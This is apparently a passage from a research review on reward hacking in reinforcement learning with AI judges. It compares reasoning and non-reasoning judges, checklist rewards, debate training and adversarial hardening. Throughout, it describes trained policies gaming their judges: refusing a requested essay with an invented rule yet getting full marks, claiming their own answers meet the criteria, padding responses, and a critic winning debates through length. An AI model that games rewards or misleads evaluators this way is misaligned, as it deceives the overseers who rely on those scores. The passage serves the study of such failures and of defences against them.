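The strategy did not transfer equally well from every policy. Liu and colleagues report that the policies based on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did not perform at the same level on the benchmark, but give no scores for them. They suspect that the original models explain the difference.

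### Which part of the reasoning judge mattered

To find out what made the reasoning judges different, the researchers changed how they trained those judges and repeated the policy training. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the gold-standard judge and what happened to the policies' gold-standard scores.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' gold-standard scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Peaked, then fell |
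| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Fell in much the same way |
| 4B, reasoning learned without the gold-standard judge's | 85.10 | Fell in much the same way |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold-standard judge's | 85.99 | Fell in much the same way |
| 8B, low reasoning effort (43 tokens) | 79.88 | Severe reward hacking |
| 8B, medium effort (200 tokens) | 85.99 | Better, but below high effort on average |
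| 4B, high effort | 85.94 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, high effort (982 tokens) | 89.34 | Rose to a high level |

The gold-standard judge wrote the rubrics, which listed what to look for in a response to a particular request. The 14B judge received them both during its training and when it graded the policies. They raised its agreement above that of every reasoning judge, but the policies trained against it still hacked it. Agreement on ordinary responses was therefore a poor guide to what the policies would learn, as accuracy was in Lyu and colleagues' experiments.

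The judges in the third and fourth rows learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, earning rewards for matching the gold-standard judge's scores without ever seeing its reasoning. The 4B version agreed with the gold-standard judge almost as well as the judge that had copied its reasoning (85.10 compared with 85.94), yet the gold-standard scores of the policies trained with these two judges moved in opposite directions. Writing a chain of thought was therefore not enough, and something in the copied reasoning caused the difference.

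Liu and colleagues set the gold-standard judge to low, medium or high reasoning effort and trained a separate 8B judge on each set of chains of thought. This covers part of the range between 10 and 8,192 tokens that Laddha and colleagues skipped. Policies gained rewards fastest from the 8B judge trained on low-effort chains of thought, and hacked it most severely. Liu and colleagues conclude that more reasoning by the judge is crucial for training stronger policies.

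That conclusion needs two qualifications. The high-effort judge wrote more, but it also had more of the gold-standard judge's reasoning to copy, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of thinking longer from that of imitating more closely. "Stronger" here means scoring higher with the gold-standard judge, which gave full marks to a refusal to write an essay. The paper also reports 85.99 for two different 8B judges, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

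### Did the reasoning judges resist, or share a blind spot?

One reading of these results is that reasoning judges are harder to hack. The other is that they pass on the stronger judge's blind spots, so a policy that learns to fool the training judge also learns to fool the gold-standard judge. A judge's total overestimate of a response has two parts:

training judge's score − true quality = (training judge's score − gold-standard score) + (gold-standard score − true quality).

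Only the first part, the gap between the two judges' scores, is visible in this experiment. If the essay refusal deserves a 0 and both judges give it a 9, the visible part is 0 and the hidden part is 9. If a non-reasoning judge gives another bad response a 9 and the gold-standard judge gives it a 1, the visible part is 8. The total error is about the same in both cases, but only the second shows up as reward hacking.

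The results for the final policies mostly support the second reading. The copied reasoning removed errors that the gold-standard judge could recognise, and the Llama policy then exploited an error that both judges made. Strong evidence for this comes from the judges that had learned to reason on their own, because the policies that hacked them did not get high scores from the gold-standard judge. A test that used the original Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge, without training it to match the gold-standard judge, also supports this reading. The policies quickly earned higher rewards from Qwen3-4B, but their gold-standard scores improved only a little.

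There is still some evidence of resistance. The gold-standard scores of policies trained on the 4B and 8B reasoning judges did not collapse, even in the hundreds of steps before the surge. Some of the slow early improvement may have been real. Reading responses from that period would help settle whether it was, but the published examples come from late in training.

It's also unclear how many models share this weakness. GPT-4.1 took no part in training the judges, so its failure suggests that the weakness is not limited to gpt-oss-120b, but both models come from OpenAI. Arena-Hard-V2 can also use Gemini 2.5 as its judge, but Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because its results are easier to reproduce. A clearer test would be to train judges on the reasoning of models from different developers, then check whether each policy gets high scores only from the model whose reasoning its judge learned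 to imitate.

The experiment had no human raters, and the only human check was the researchers' reading of 100 responses. Even a small human evaluation would probably have exposed the policy, because a person who had asked for an essay would hardly be satisfied with an invented rule against essays. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained.

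### Tests with checklists

No other group appears to have repeated this experiment directly. In the closest independent test, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI trained policies on medical and scientific questions. A judge marked each item on a checklist as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share of items met. One judge was GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, and the other was gpt-oss-120b, Liu and colleagues' gold-standard judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results.

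Every 25 steps, the researchers took the items the judge had newly marked as met and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In about a third of all these cases, the judge treated something absent or unstated as present in the response, much as judges of logic proofs supplied missing premises.

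This is better evidence that a strong reasoning judge can resist hacking, because the panel was independent of the judge that supplied the rewards. It isn't a clean test of reasoning, though, because the two judges differ in much more than reasoning, and both were prompted to explain each mark. Each combination of judge and subject also had only one main training run. The checklist itself may have blocked the strategy that Liu and colleagues found, since a refusal contains little of the specific content that a medical checklist requires.

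Even with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the medical policy did not clearly improve. The panel preferred the trained policy's responses on 85.8% of requests when it used the checklists, but preferred the original model's responses on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. The trained policy's responses were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the checklists' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for checking correctness or penalising unwanted content. Even a judge that applies such a checklist perfectly will therefore reward a policy for padding its responses.

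Self-praise has also appeared in other training runs that use checklists. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes policies that gained points by claiming that their responses were correct or met the criteria. After 600 steps of one run, the judge gave full marks to all eight responses on 41% of requests. On those requests, the checklist score gives GRPO nothing to learn from. To measure the effect of self-praise, the researchers searched for responses with such claims and had Qwen3-32B regrade them, with instructions not to give credit for the claims alone. This method works only after someone has noticed the strategy, and similar instructions used by Liu and colleagues failed with gpt-oss-120b.

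### Attempts to make judges harder to fool

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) gave the judge an opposing argument instead of a warning. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the ordinary version, the policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy on test problems peaked and then declined. In the debate version, the same policy also played a critic that argued the solution was wrong. If the judge's votes gave the solution a reward of *r*, the critic received 1 − *r*.

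With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the known answers. It also held up as training continued, which matters more in practice because a developer without known answers can't tell when to stop. But the critic could hack the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every debate, so the researchers limited it to 150 words.

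Other work from 2026 repairs the checklists. *RubricArmor* (2026) fixes their defects before training starts, while *CARE* (2026) compares a policy's responses with model answers and adds new criteria when it detects reward hacking. Some researchers have tried to harden reward models that output only a number. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to find a reward model's weaknesses and another to recognise responses that exploit them from the reward model's internal activity. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) finds that policies drift less when their reward models have trained on adversarial examples. It also finds that an AI judge prefers these policies' responses, but given the Arena-Hard-V2 results, that preference is weak evidence that a policy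 has stopped exploiting AI judges.

Another approach is to keep training the judge along with the policy. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), the judge learns to tell the policy's answers from reference answers and never sees the reasoning behind them, so a persuasive derivation cannot influence it. On integer multiplication, this worked as well as rewarding correct answers directly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a judge and a policy that adapt to each other can also settle on shared errors, and recommends anchoring them to outside preferences or keeping strong adversarial pressure on both.
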